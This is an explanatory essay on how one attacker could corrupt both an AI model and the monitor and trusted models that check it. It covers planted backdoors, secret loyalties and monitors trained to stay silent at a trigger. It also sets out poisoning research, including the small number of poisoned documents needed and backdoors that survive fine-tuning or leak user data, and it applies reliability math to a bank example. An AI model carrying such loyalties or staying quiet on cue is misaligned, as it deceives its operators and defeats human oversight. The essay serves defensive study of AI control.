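# When one attacker tampers with an AI model and with the models that check it

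## How AI models are used to check one another, and what this assumes

Organisations increasingly use AI models to check other AI models, mostly because there is too much for people to read. A model that writes software or runs commands on a company's servers can take thousands of actions in a day, so a second model reads them all and passes the doubtful ones to a person. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses existing Claude models to monitor AI agents on its own infrastructure and to assess the alignment of newly trained models, meaning whether those models pursue the aims their developer intended. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) says that the developers of the most capable models increasingly oversee AI with AI, and that the people in charge may struggle to verify the oversight itself.

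Such checking can guard against a model that picked up bad aims by accident in training. It may also have to deal with a model that somebody deliberately gave bad aims. An attacker who can tamper with the working model may also be able to tamper with its checkers, directly or through something they all depend on, in which case the checks fail along with the model.

### Three models and an engineer

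Suppose a bank uses AI to maintain its payment software. The bank is the operator, and it runs three models.

Model A, the policy model, is the capable model that does the work, and the rest of the arrangement exists to check it. It receives a task, such as finding out why some customers have paid twice, along with a copy of the code and a set of tools. It decides which files to read, what to change and which commands to run.

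Model B is the monitor, and the bank buys it from a different vendor. Before any of A's actions takes effect, B receives the task, the proposed action and any reasoning A wrote, and scores how suspicious the action looks. Model C, the trusted model, is small and much less capable than the other two, and could not do A's job. It receives the same task and proposed action, but not B's score, and judges only whether the action does anything the task did not call for.

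If B's score stays under a threshold and C finds nothing, the action goes ahead. If either one raises an alarm, the software holds the action and an engineer decides. She also reads a random sample of the actions that passed, because otherwise the bank would never learn what its checkers miss. The threshold depends largely on how much time she has, because one set too low would send her more harmless edits than she can review.

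The bank uses C, even though B is the better reader, because B is also a capable model, and any doubts the bank has about A partly apply to B. C will miss more than B, but the bank believes that C has no hidden behavior.

Researchers call a set of rules like this a control protocol. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares the idea to "zero trust" in network security, where no user or device is trusted just for being behind the firewall. An operator who takes this approach accepts uncertainty about the model and tries to catch or block bad behaviour while it runs. Besides real-time monitoring, the report lists narrow limits on what a model may do alone, isolated environments that contain the damage, and inspection of the model's intermediate reasoning. Some monitors, unlike B, cannot stop an action before it happens.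 In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed safeguards that include monitoring after the fact, classifiers that block, and AI-assisted review of code changes.

### The argument for safety, and the part nobody writes down

The bank's confidence rests on a short argument.

1. C is honest, because it is too weak to scheme. (Call this the honesty premise.)
2. A and B do not fail on the same occasions for the same reason. (The independence premise.)
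3. So a harmful action passes only if unrelated failures coincide.

In this literature, scheming means hiding one's real aims from overseers while working towards them. Under the honesty premise, C may often be wrong, but never deliberately. The conclusion depends on the failures being unrelated. If they are, the bank should rarely be so unlucky that A attempts something harmful and B and C both overlook it.

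Both premises are reasonable as long as the misalignment is emergent, meaning that it arose in training without anyone intending it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Banerjee, 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers fine-tuned models only on examples of insecure code. The models then endorsed violence and asserted that AIs should enslave humans, though nobody had asked them to.

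To deceive its operator unaided, a model has to work out that it is being watched, guess what the watcher would object to, choose an action that will go unnoticed, and keep any sign of the deception out of its written reasoning. A small model is bad at all of this, which is a reason to expect it to be honest. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published in February 2026 about the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, relies in part on the same kind of inference. It argues that ambitious harm under monitoring is very difficult for the model because it has limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down and to carry out long plans. Anthropic also reports that when its researchers tried to produce misaligned models as test subjects, small changes to the usual training did not readily yield a model that was subtly or coherently misaligned. Models trained to lie about certain things tended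 to admit it when pressed.

Independence has a simpler basis. Different vendors use different data and reward different things, so a bad habit that A acquired from one badly designed exercise has no particular reason to turn up in B. Here, though, Banerjee raises a real difficulty. How hard it is to align a model is a fact about the world, not about any one company. If it is very hard, every developer may fail at once, and if it is easy they may all succeed; only in between would one get it right while another does not. So even emergent misalignment may be correlated across vendors. That weakens the independence premise without destroying it, because two models that each went wrong on their own still have no common goal and no agreed signal. B would have to recognise what A was up to and have some reason of its own to let it through. (They may also share an honest blind spot, which needs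 no misalignment at all.)

The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that nobody tampered with B or C. This hardly needs stating for emergent misalignment, because that scenario involves no attacker. But if someone deliberately put the misalignment into a model, which is called engineered misalignment, the premise can no longer be assumed, and the other two premises lose their support.

If an attacker has tampered with C, the bank can no longer infer from C's weakness that it is honest. C is too weak to devise a deception, but the attacker can devise one and train C to carry it out. For example, a small model can be trained to report no concern whenever a certain phrase appears, without doing any scheming of its own. In one experiment from Anthropic's exercise, the model kept revealing its hidden objective until the researchers added intensive training to stop it. That is reassuring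 about hidden objectives that arise by accident, but less so about planted ones, because an attacker would probably do the extra training.

The bank inferred that the models would fail independently because they had separate origins. That inference breaks down if one attacker reaches both vendors, or a dataset or supplier they share, because the same cue can then trigger both A's harmful act and B's silence. This is common-mode compromise, in which one act or campaign of tampering makes several models fail together. Because the attacker has arranged for the failures to coincide, an estimate of how often they would coincide by chance no longer applies. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a version of this worry in which a password that strips one model of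 its safeguards might also hijack the monitoring models that would have reported the attack.

### What an attacker can plant

Four terms recur in this literature, and they are easy to run together.

Data poisoning means changing a model's behaviour by putting chosen material into its training data. Banerjee and Aarne recount that in 2025 a single security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that users could then get round R1's safety guardrails.

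The method can produce a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a coding model might write sound code until the context shows that it is working on US government software, and then add subtle vulnerabilities. The trigger can be a phrase, a random string or, for an autonomous drone, a visual marker that makes the drone fail to engage. Ordinary testing seldom includes the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can appear normal.

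A secret loyalty is a planted, undisclosed tendency to advance the interests of a particular actor, called the principal. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models with a deliberately narrow loyalty. The models behave like normal assistants unless a user shows extreme views that would help one particular politician if acted on, in which case they encourage the user to act. In test conversations that met these conditions, the models gave this encouragement about 70% of the time. The rate was the same for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the largest, with 32 billion. When the researchers substituted a different politician, the models gave it in at most 1% of conversations.

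The line between a backdoor and a secret loyalty is partly a matter of judgement. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) places loyalties on two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Breadth of activation runs from a narrow trigger that the attacker defined to a model that continuously weighs the context for itself. Breadth of action runs from a single act fixed in advance to whatever the model judges useful to its principal. A plain backdoor that serves somebody's interests is narrow on both dimensions, and Lamerton and Roger's models are somewhat broader. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term "sophisticated secret loyalties" for the far end, where a model schemes on its principal's behalf without any trigger. They add that the tampering itself might be technically identical to that behind a backdoor;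 the difference is how much the model can do with it.

People rightly worry most about a broadly loyal and highly capable model, since it could pass its loyalty on to its successors. But the attacker in the bank example can corrupt the checkers with something much narrower. Model A has to do something harmful and do it well, while B and C only have to raise no alarm when given a cue. Banerjee and Aarne judge basic backdoors to be technically feasible already, whereas sophisticated loyalties require situational awareness and agency that, in their view, current models lack. Corrupting a checker may therefore be easier than corrupting the model it checks.

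### Who would do it

Banerjee and Aarne name four kinds of attacker and consider states the most likely. States have money, skilled teams and a record of attacks on industrial control systems and nuclear programmes. The main deterrent for them is the diplomatic consequences of getting caught.

Insiders come next, rated "moderately likely". The two authors write more about executives than about the more obvious insider, an engineer who has a grievance or was recruited by a foreign power. Executives can often override security controls and can pass off unusual access as a business need. The state and insider categories overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee.

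On this account, terrorist groups are also moderately likely to try but less likely to succeed, because small budgets and modest skills push them towards crude poisoning of public datasets. Criminals are not on the list, because ransomware pays better for less effort. Too much would have to go right for them to profit from, for example, poisoning a model that hedge funds consult and trading on the result.

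The remaining attacker is a misaligned AI agent that tampers with the training of the model that will succeed it. The agent's own bad aims arose by accident, but it tampers with its successor on purpose. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, paraphrases the report as defining misalignment as naturally emerging if no mind, human or AI, brought it about deliberately, and as engineered otherwise. By that definition, the successor's misalignment is engineered. AI agents already write code and generate training data at the companies that build them, so this attacker would start with unusual access.

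### Whether tampering belongs in a safety analysis

Some of the most detailed safety analyses leave out deliberate tampering. Anthropic's February report covers only threats that come largely from a model's own actions and excludes those in which intentional human harm plays a central role. There is a decent case for putting emergent misalignment first, because it needs no attacker and so can arise in any training run. Catching one misaligned model also doesn't stop the next run from producing another.

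Banerjee, who works on tampering, goes further and argues that secret loyalties are strictly easier to defend against. Defenders can rehearse the attacker's procedure and study the traces it leaves, though he calls this point weak. They can monitor the chat logs of the people who would have to direct the work. Once they trace a loyalty to its author, they can shut that author out. They can also test for a short list of suspects, perhaps 25 high-priority principals, or 500 to 2,000 if every relevant insider is included. His last reason applies directly to the bank. A loyalty in one company's model will probably not appear in another's, because one principal is unlikely to infiltrate every leading developer at once, so models from different companies can check each other.

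By August 2026 Anthropic's risk report treated engineered misalignment as a separate item. Anthropic rated the risk low because it considered a capable backdoor difficult to plant unnoticed and thought few people would have a motive to cause catastrophe that way. The same report raised the overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On thezvi's reading, the rating for engineered misalignment would by itself have kept the overall rating from going any lower. He is also sceptical of arguments that assume the company would notice problems, and points to an evaluation in which an AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times before a retrospective review found it.

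Others call tampering neglected. Banerjee and Aarne observe that market forces protect the availability of AI systems and that a published framework covers the threats and defences for theft of model weights, but that nothing equivalent exists for integrity, meaning freedom from secret or unauthorised changes. Kwon and colleagues call secret loyalties a "distinct, neglected threat" and want technical researchers to prioritise them, partly because a loyalty to someone in particular gives defenders something specific to look for. Forethought concedes that these attacks become truly catastrophic only once AI matches human experts at AI research, but argues for starting early so that defences have time to mature.

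How early is early enough depends on how well today's tests work, and the evidence on that has changed. In a January 2026 note, Forethought guessed that audits which only question a model and observe its answers could probably catch a secret loyalty. In May, Lamerton and Roger tried five such techniques on their models. The detection rate was zero when the auditors didn't know whom the models were loyal to, and no technique exceeded 17% on any model when they did. This makes Forethought's guess look optimistic, but it doesn't settle what an audit of a leading model would find, because the models were small, their loyalty was narrow, and each figure rests on 30 responses.

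The dispute is mostly about priorities. The case for studying emergent misalignment first still holds, but an analysis of emergent misalignment cannot stand alone. In its February report, Anthropic takes reassurance from the good record of earlier, similarly trained models. It also acknowledges that data poisoning or other sabotage of training could change a model's alignment substantially even if capabilities and methods stayed the same, and that it cannot definitively rule this out. In its account of the same model, quoted by NDTV, the company says it expects backdoors from deliberate poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch". Its reassurance about accidental misalignment therefore depends on the assumption that nobody has interfered with training.

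Banerjee's argument from separate companies is the best answer available to the bank. He would worry less unless a single actor could compromise every frontier company, or one company pulled so far ahead that no peer remained to check it. But an attacker doesn't need to compromise every frontier company to defeat the bank's arrangement, only the three models the bank runs.

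## The arithmetic of joint failure, and what an attacker changes

The bank is safe as long as A, B and C seldom fail on the same action. Reactor and aircraft engineers have estimated this kind of risk for decades, because they also rely on backups that should fail independently but sometimes fail together.

They classify coinciding failures by cause. Failures are independent when one gives no information about the others, so they coincide only by chance. For example, B might miss a harmful edit because the file is unusually long, while C misses it because C reads that programming language badly. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several components, though not necessarily in the same way. A garbled task description might lead B to score the edit too low and C to run out of time and report nothing. In a common-mode failure, the components also fail in the same way, as when B and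 C both misread the same line and pass the edit as harmless. Many writers use "common-cause" and "common-mode" interchangeably, and the bank can too, since the edit goes through either way.

### The share of failures with a common cause

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to quantify shared causes of failure. Suppose each of the bank's AI models has a probability p of failing on a given task, where A fails by attempting something harmful and B and C fail by letting it through. In the beta-factor model, a share β of each AI model's failures comes from causes that affect every AI model at once, and the remaining share, 1 − β, comes from causes that affect one alone.

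All three models can then fail together in two ways. The shared cause may strike, which has probability βp. Or three separate causes may happen to coincide, which has probability of about ((1 − β)p)³. So, to a close approximation:

P(all three fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)³

If p is 0.01 and the failures are independent, β is zero and the probability of joint failure is 0.01³, or one in a million. If β is 0.1 instead, the shared cause contributes 0.001 and coincidence contributes 0.0000007. The total is about one in a thousand, a thousand times higher than in the independent case, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

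The term βp stays the same however many models there are. If failures were independent, adding a fourth model would cut the bank's chance that all the models fail together from one in a million to one in a hundred million. With β at 0.1, that chance would stay at about one in a thousand, even with fifty models. Halving β would reduce it more than adding any number of models.

The bank needs a value for β. Engineers with no data of their own have often started from about 0.1, but nuclear practice doesn't rely on one number. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handbook for assessing plant risk includes the beta-factor model and two models with more parameters. It covers both a generic starting estimate for the parameters and estimates for particular types of component. Risk assessments of US commercial plants now mostly use the two models with more parameters, according to *Common-Cause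 Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, 2026). Those models can represent a cause that disables only two of four pumps, which β alone cannot.

The numbers come from failure reports filed by plant operators. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory pick out the equipment failures that belong to common-cause events and code them into a database, according to an NRC report on the database. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) estimates the parameters from data through 2020. Someone also has to judge which components belong in one group, usually because they share a mission, a manufacturer, a maintenance crew or an environment. That judgement can also err on the side of caution, since uncertainties in the modelling can lead to overestimates, according to NRC guidance on grouping.

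The bank has no such history for its three models, so its β of 0.1 is a guess. Researchers have measured how strongly language models' errors correlate, but on test questions, which are a much weaker basis for estimating β than decades of failure reports.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Software doesn't wear out the way a pump does. A program that fails on a particular input will generally fail on it every time until somebody fixes the fault. Whether it fails on a given occasion therefore depends mainly on which input it receives, so separately written programs can fail together even when nothing connects the people who wrote them.

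Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the mathematics of joint failure. They consider all the programmers who might write a program to a given specification, and define θ(x) as the proportion whose program would fail on input x. In effect, θ(x) measures how hard x is.

Now draw two programmers at random. On a given input, both programs fail with probability θ(x)², because the two draws are independent. But the input is random as well, so the overall probability is the average of θ² over all the inputs that might arrive. A standard identity splits that average in two:

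P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single program, and E[θ]² is the rate at which two programs would both fail if their failures were independent. Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. A variance is never negative, so on average, assuming independence can make a pair of programs look more reliable than it is, but never less reliable.

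Suppose θ is 0.5 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest. A single program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail with probability 0.005², or 0.000025. The true probability is 0.01 × 0.5², or 0.0025, which is a hundred times higher. This is because the first program fails only on inputs in the hard 1%, where the second program fails with probability 0.5 rather than 0.005.

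Eckhardt and Lee proved that two programs drawn in this way fail independently only if θ is the same for every input, leaving aside inputs that never occur. They thought this unlikely in most applications. Nor does a low failure rate rescue the assumption, because what matters is the spread of difficulty and not its level. In one hypothetical population, where the average program failed twice in 10,000 runs, they calculated that a majority vote among five programs would cut failures about a hundredfold. The independence assumption predicted a cut of more than a hundred-thousandfold. To get below one failure in a billion would take seventeen programs instead of five. (They invented the distribution, since nobody had measured a real one.)

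The same reasoning applies to monitors. Some harmful edits are hard for any reader to spot, such as a change to a rounding rule spread over six files. B and C will both tend to miss such edits, even though they come from different companies and nobody has tampered with either.

There is a way out, at least on paper. In Eckhardt and Lee's model both programs come from the same population, so whatever is hard for one is hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two programs come from different populations, for example because one team has to use a different programming language or a different way of testing. Each population has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes:

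P(both fail) = E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The variance term is now a covariance, which can be negative. In the earlier example, if 1% of inputs are hard for the first method and a different 1% are hard for the second, each program still fails on 0.5% of inputs, but the two never fail together, which is better than independence. If half of each method's hard inputs are also hard for the other, the chance that both programs fail is 0.00125, which is half the original figure but still fifty times the figure for independent failures.

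Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller had found one negative case in experimental data, but it was rather contrived. The more modest lesson is that equally good methods should work better together if they differ somewhat than if they don't differ at all.

That proviso matters to the bank. The three authors discuss a protection system in which either of two channels can shut down a plant. The bank's checkers are arranged in the same way, because an alarm from B or C is enough to hold an action. The authors point out that a pair built by two very different methods can do worse than a pair built by one good method, if the second method is poor. Suppose B misses half of the hard 1% of harmful edits and nothing else. A second monitor of the same kind would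 give a joint miss rate of 0.0025, as before. If C instead misses 60% of harmful edits of every kind, its errors are unrelated to B's, and the joint rate is 0.005 × 0.6, or 0.003. The bank would then miss slightly more harmful edits with the unrelated checker, which is one drawback of choosing C for honesty rather than skill.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

By the 1980s some engineers were already relying on N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program and a vote among the results decides the output. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways used two for signalling. Much of the case for the technique rested on the expectation that separate teams would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that expectation statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence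 in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Students in graduate and senior-level classes, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The task came from an aerospace company. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, check them against fifteen geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked alone, were told not to discuss the project, and emailed any questions. Each finished program then had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program.

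Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. Each run produced 241 values, and any discrepancy counted as a failure.

The programs were good: six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If they had failed independently, at their individual failure rates, more than one program would have failed on about 126 inputs. The actual number was 1,255. Two programs failed on 551 of those inputs, three failed on 343, and eight failed on two of the inputs. The test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

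In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, which counts against the idea that students at the same university had learned the same bad habits. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in pure mathematics but false on a computer with limited precision. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a line, allowed for an angle of zero but forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shared several faults with others.

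Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result did not show that N-version programming fails to work, because they had tested only one application and the programs were short. Littlewood and colleagues recount that when Knight and Leveson examined every possible trio of programs with a majority vote, the trios were on average ten times as reliable as single programs. Some trios, though, were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average does not guarantee that a particular trio will be more reliable than a single program.

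The experiment drew a lot of criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the technique, and three of his former students. They said that their own experiments had produced different results, and that Knight and Leveson had used a "casual programming process", inadequate testing and too small a problem. They believed a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson eventually published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Its tone is fairly exasperated, but most of its points are good.

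On the conflicting results, they replied that they could find no evidence that the UCLA group had tested independence. That group had counted identical faults in the code and found few. A vote can go wrong when programs fail on the same input, and programs with quite different faults can do that. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined the faults in the 27 programs and offered an explanation of how this happens.

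On quality, they noted that their programs failed on average 0.07% of the time, compared with 27% in one of the UCLA experiments (though they conceded that its test inputs may have been deliberately hard). On scale, both sides' programs were tiny by industrial standards. The later UCLA study had a 64-page specification, compared with their six pages, but only because it told the programmers which algorithms to use, which leaves less room for them to differ. One former student, Mark Joseph, also objected to counting a joint failure when the programs had gone wrong in different ways. They answered that by that standard, any program that aborts on every run is perfectly reliable. This dispute doesn't matter for the bank, because B and C can let an edit through in only one way.

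A replication is stronger evidence than any of these replies. NASA led a second experiment, with 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 inputs, using a development method close to the one the critics recommended. One of the critics, John Kelly, was on the team. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reports that this experiment reached the same conclusion as the first. Even so, a 2005 paper co-written by another of the critics, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk), still described fault correlation as a debatable topic. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) attributes the recent revival of interest in the technique to language models, which have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program.

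Independence should therefore be measured rather than assumed, but measuring it takes a great many tests when failures must be rare. According to Littlewood and colleagues, showing with 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in a thousand demands takes about 4,600 tests without a failure. The number of tests grows in proportion as the failure rate shrinks, so the bank would need about 4.6 million to confirm its rate of one in a million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the extreme reliability some safety-critical systems demand.

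### An attacker does not draw at random

The arithmetic so far assumes that nobody is trying to make the models fail. Eckhardt and Lee assume that the programs are a random sample of what programmers might have written, and that inputs arrive at random from a stable pattern of use. An attacker breaks both assumptions by changing the programs and then choosing the input.

Suppose somebody has planted the same backdoor in A, B and C, and that the trigger would turn up by chance in one task out of ten million. In ordinary use, the backdoor raises each model's failure rate by one in ten million, which nobody would notice. Even 4.6 million ordinary test tasks would probably not include the trigger once. But if the backdoor is reliable, all three models are certain to fail together when the attacker supplies the trigger.

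The other models of joint failure do no better against an attacker. A β estimated from accident reports describes how often shared causes lead to failures when nobody is looking for them, but an attacker does look for them. Once an attack on a shared dependency succeeds, the relevant β is the share of AI models that the dependency affects, which may be all of them. A negative covariance doesn't help either, because even if B and C have perfectly complementary blind spots, both could pass an edit if someone has trained each of them to stay quiet at the same cue. The accident figure is still useful as a lower bound on the bank's true risk.

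For deliberate tampering, a better starting point is the price of the cheapest attack that works. List everything whose compromise would corrupt at least one model: the vendors themselves, and whatever data, software and suppliers they use. Next to each item, write down which models it reaches and what it would cost to compromise. The attacker needs a set of items that between them reach every model, and will prefer the cheapest such set. (Computer scientists know this as the weighted set cover problem.)

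The numbers here and the probabilities further on are invented for illustration. Breaking into any one vendor takes the attacker 10 units of effort. The vendors share a supplier, and compromising it takes 15 units and reaches every model that uses the supplier.

| The bank's arrangement | Cheapest attack | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, no shared supplier | Three vendor break-ins | 30 |
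| Three models, all using the supplier | The supplier | 15 |
| Four models, all using the supplier | The supplier | 15 |
| Three models, one moved off the supplier | The supplier and one vendor | 25 |
| Three models, two moved off the supplier | Three vendor break-ins | 30 |

Attacking through the shared supplier cuts the cost of the attack from 30 to 15. Adding a fourth vendor that uses the same supplier leaves that cost at 15, and the bank has to pay for another contract. Moving one of the original three models off that supplier raises the cost to 25, so it is a much better use of the bank's money. Moving a second model adds only 5 more, because the supplier would then give the attacker access to just one model, and breaking into that model's vendor directly would cost less.

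Unlike the probabilities in the earlier formulas, these prices determine whether a given attacker succeeds. An attacker with 20 to spend will defeat an arrangement that costs 15 to defeat, but not one that costs 25. An attacker with 100 can defeat all five arrangements, and an attacker with 5 can defeat none. Vendor diversity therefore protects against attackers within a particular range of budgets, and only where it adds to the list of things they have to compromise.

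In practice, the bank would not know any of these costs accurately, and the attacker might not either. But without knowing them, the bank can still work out the fewest compromises that would reach all three models. If one is enough, the bank knows where to look first. The list should also include things that aren't models, such as the software that reads B's score and C's verdict and then releases the action, since anyone who controls that software can ignore both checkers.

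Separate vendors also raise the attacker's risk of discovery, so counting only money makes them look less useful than they are. Suppose each break-in carries a 30% risk of discovery, independently of the others. If all the models depend on a shared supplier, the attacker needs one break-in and the risk is 30%. Moving one model off the supplier means the attacker needs two, which raises the risk to 51%. With three separate vendors, the attacker needs three, and the risk is about 66% (1 − 0.7³). For a state, whose main deterrent is the diplomatic consequences of getting caught, the difference between 30% and 66% might well matter more than the difference between spending 15 and 30.

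This arithmetic supports Banerjee's view that one actor is unlikely to infiltrate several developers at once, as long as the actor has to infiltrate each one separately. It also means that a vendor can stop the attack on the bank by finding the tampering and repairing only its own model, because one sound checker can hold the action and a sound A would not attempt it.

The 66% figure also assumes that the vendors detect break-ins independently. If the attacker uses the same technique against every vendor, and it gets past either everyone's security or nobody's, then three break-ins carry the same 30% risk of detection as one. The real figure is probably in between. Different security teams and logging would move it towards 66%, and a shared intrusion-detection product would move it towards 30%. Timing also matters, because a vendor that finds the break-in a month after the attacker has used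 the trigger is too late to stop the payments.

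## How poisoned data and inherited weights reach several models

An attacker may be able to corrupt several models without breaking into any developer's systems. Developers often build models from the same materials: text from the public web, the published weights of other models, and text that other models have written. Anyone who tampers with one of these may reach every developer that uses it, however good their own security is.

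### Public text that several developers collect

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the public web. Developers collect this text separately, but the same web document, including one that ties a trigger to some behaviour, can end up in several of their datasets.

Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison, because they are trained on more text and the attacker would have to supply more of it. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models work with), 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment below.

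At least for simple behaviours, the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays roughly constant as models and their training sets grow. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set, meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

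The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a pretrained model into a product. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how often the attack worked.

If the number of documents needed to corrupt a model is roughly constant, one batch could be enough for all three of the bank's models, even though they differ so much in size. A batch large enough to corrupt C might be far too small for A if the attacker instead needed a fixed share of the training data.

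There is less evidence about what an attacker could make the models do. Besides gibberish and compliance, Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that switches the model from English to German. None of these behaviours requires the model to assess a situation or pursue a goal, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours would take more poisoned documents. This uncertainty applies mainly to A, because B and C only have to stay quiet at a cue, which is closer to switching languages.

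But after pretraining, developers still have to train B and C to follow instructions and behave safely before using them as monitors. The experiment did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic training of this kind, and the researchers describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

A small number of poisoned examples can also make a model take harmful actions, at least when the attacker can reach the fine-tuning data. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained AI agents for customer service and web browsing and planted a backdoor that made them leak confidential user information. In the customer-service setting, 40 poisoned examples among about 4,000 had no effect, 80 produced a leak in 1% of tasks, and 100 produced one in 97%. The web agent needed at least 225 before it leaked anything. Fine-tuning data usually comes from narrower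 sources than the open web, including human data suppliers, so these figures are better evidence of how little poison an agent needs than of how easily an outsider could deliver it.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) later found cases in which clean data made a backdoor stronger, which suggests that the number of poisoned examples is not all that counts. They fine-tuned two small models on 600 examples meant to bring out a nineteenth-century persona when a trigger appeared. On their own, these examples produced the persona in at most 10% of answers. When the researchers mixed in 20,000 clean examples of the same kind of task, the rate rose to 72% for one model and 77% for the other, and it stayed low without the trigger. In a small image classifier, errors on marked images similarly rose from 9.8% to 60.5%.

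Their explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. The trigger and the task always occur together, so training can link the behaviour to either, and tends to link it to the task. The behaviour then doesn't show up in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task contain the task without the behaviour, so training can only link the behaviour to the trigger. Unrelated clean data helped much less, and often not at all.

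Two developers could therefore collect the same poisoned documents and only one of them end up with a working backdoor, depending on what other data each used. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by itself may also wrongly conclude that it is harmless. Clarke and colleagues worked with small models and did not test pretraining, and in their experiments too much clean data could weaken the effect again once poisoned examples became very rare. The "near-constant" finding may not hold for every behaviour or stage of training.

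For the attack on the bank to work, at least 250 or so documents would have to get into each of three training sets, and the backdoor would have to survive each developer's further training. Souly and colleagues skipped the collection stage by putting the documents straight into the training data. In practice, one developer may never visit the site, another may discard its pages as low quality, and a third may have finished collecting before the documents appeared. If each developer independently had a 50% chance of ending up with the backdoor, the chance that all three would is one in eight. The real chances are unknown, and similar collection methods would make the outcomes less independent. The attacker also can't easily find out which models the documents reached.

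### Products built from the same weights

A company can sell a model without pretraining one. It can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, fine-tune it on its own data and give it a new name. If the vendors of B and C both did this with the same download, the bank's two contracts would cover models built from the same base model. Someone who tampered with that base model would not need to get poisoned data into either vendor's training data, because a fine-tuned model starts with everything in the base model's weights, including any backdoor.

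A vendor's own fine-tuning on clean data may not remove a backdoor from inherited weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights to reduce errors on the training examples. If none of those examples contains the trigger, the backdoor never causes an error, so the training doesn't directly counteract it. The backdoor may still fade as a side effect of other changes, and several groups have measured how much.

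Even the most encouraging result for vendors shows a backdoor surviving fine-tuning. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor that made a model reveal its hidden instructions, then fine-tuned the model to classify news articles. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, against 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so a buyer comparing their accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see*, which attributes the work to Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo, concludes that a vendor's assurance about its own curated data is not enough.

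Boisvert and colleagues found that backdoors survived fine-tuning on clean data almost intact. They fine-tuned backdoored customer-service agents on up to 5,000 clean examples, mostly general tool use with some airline bookings, and the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time. For the web agents, they used a clean version of the dataset they had originally poisoned. This should have been more effective, but the backdoor's success rate stayed at 100%. Meanwhile, the agents got better at their ordinary tasks, at least at first.

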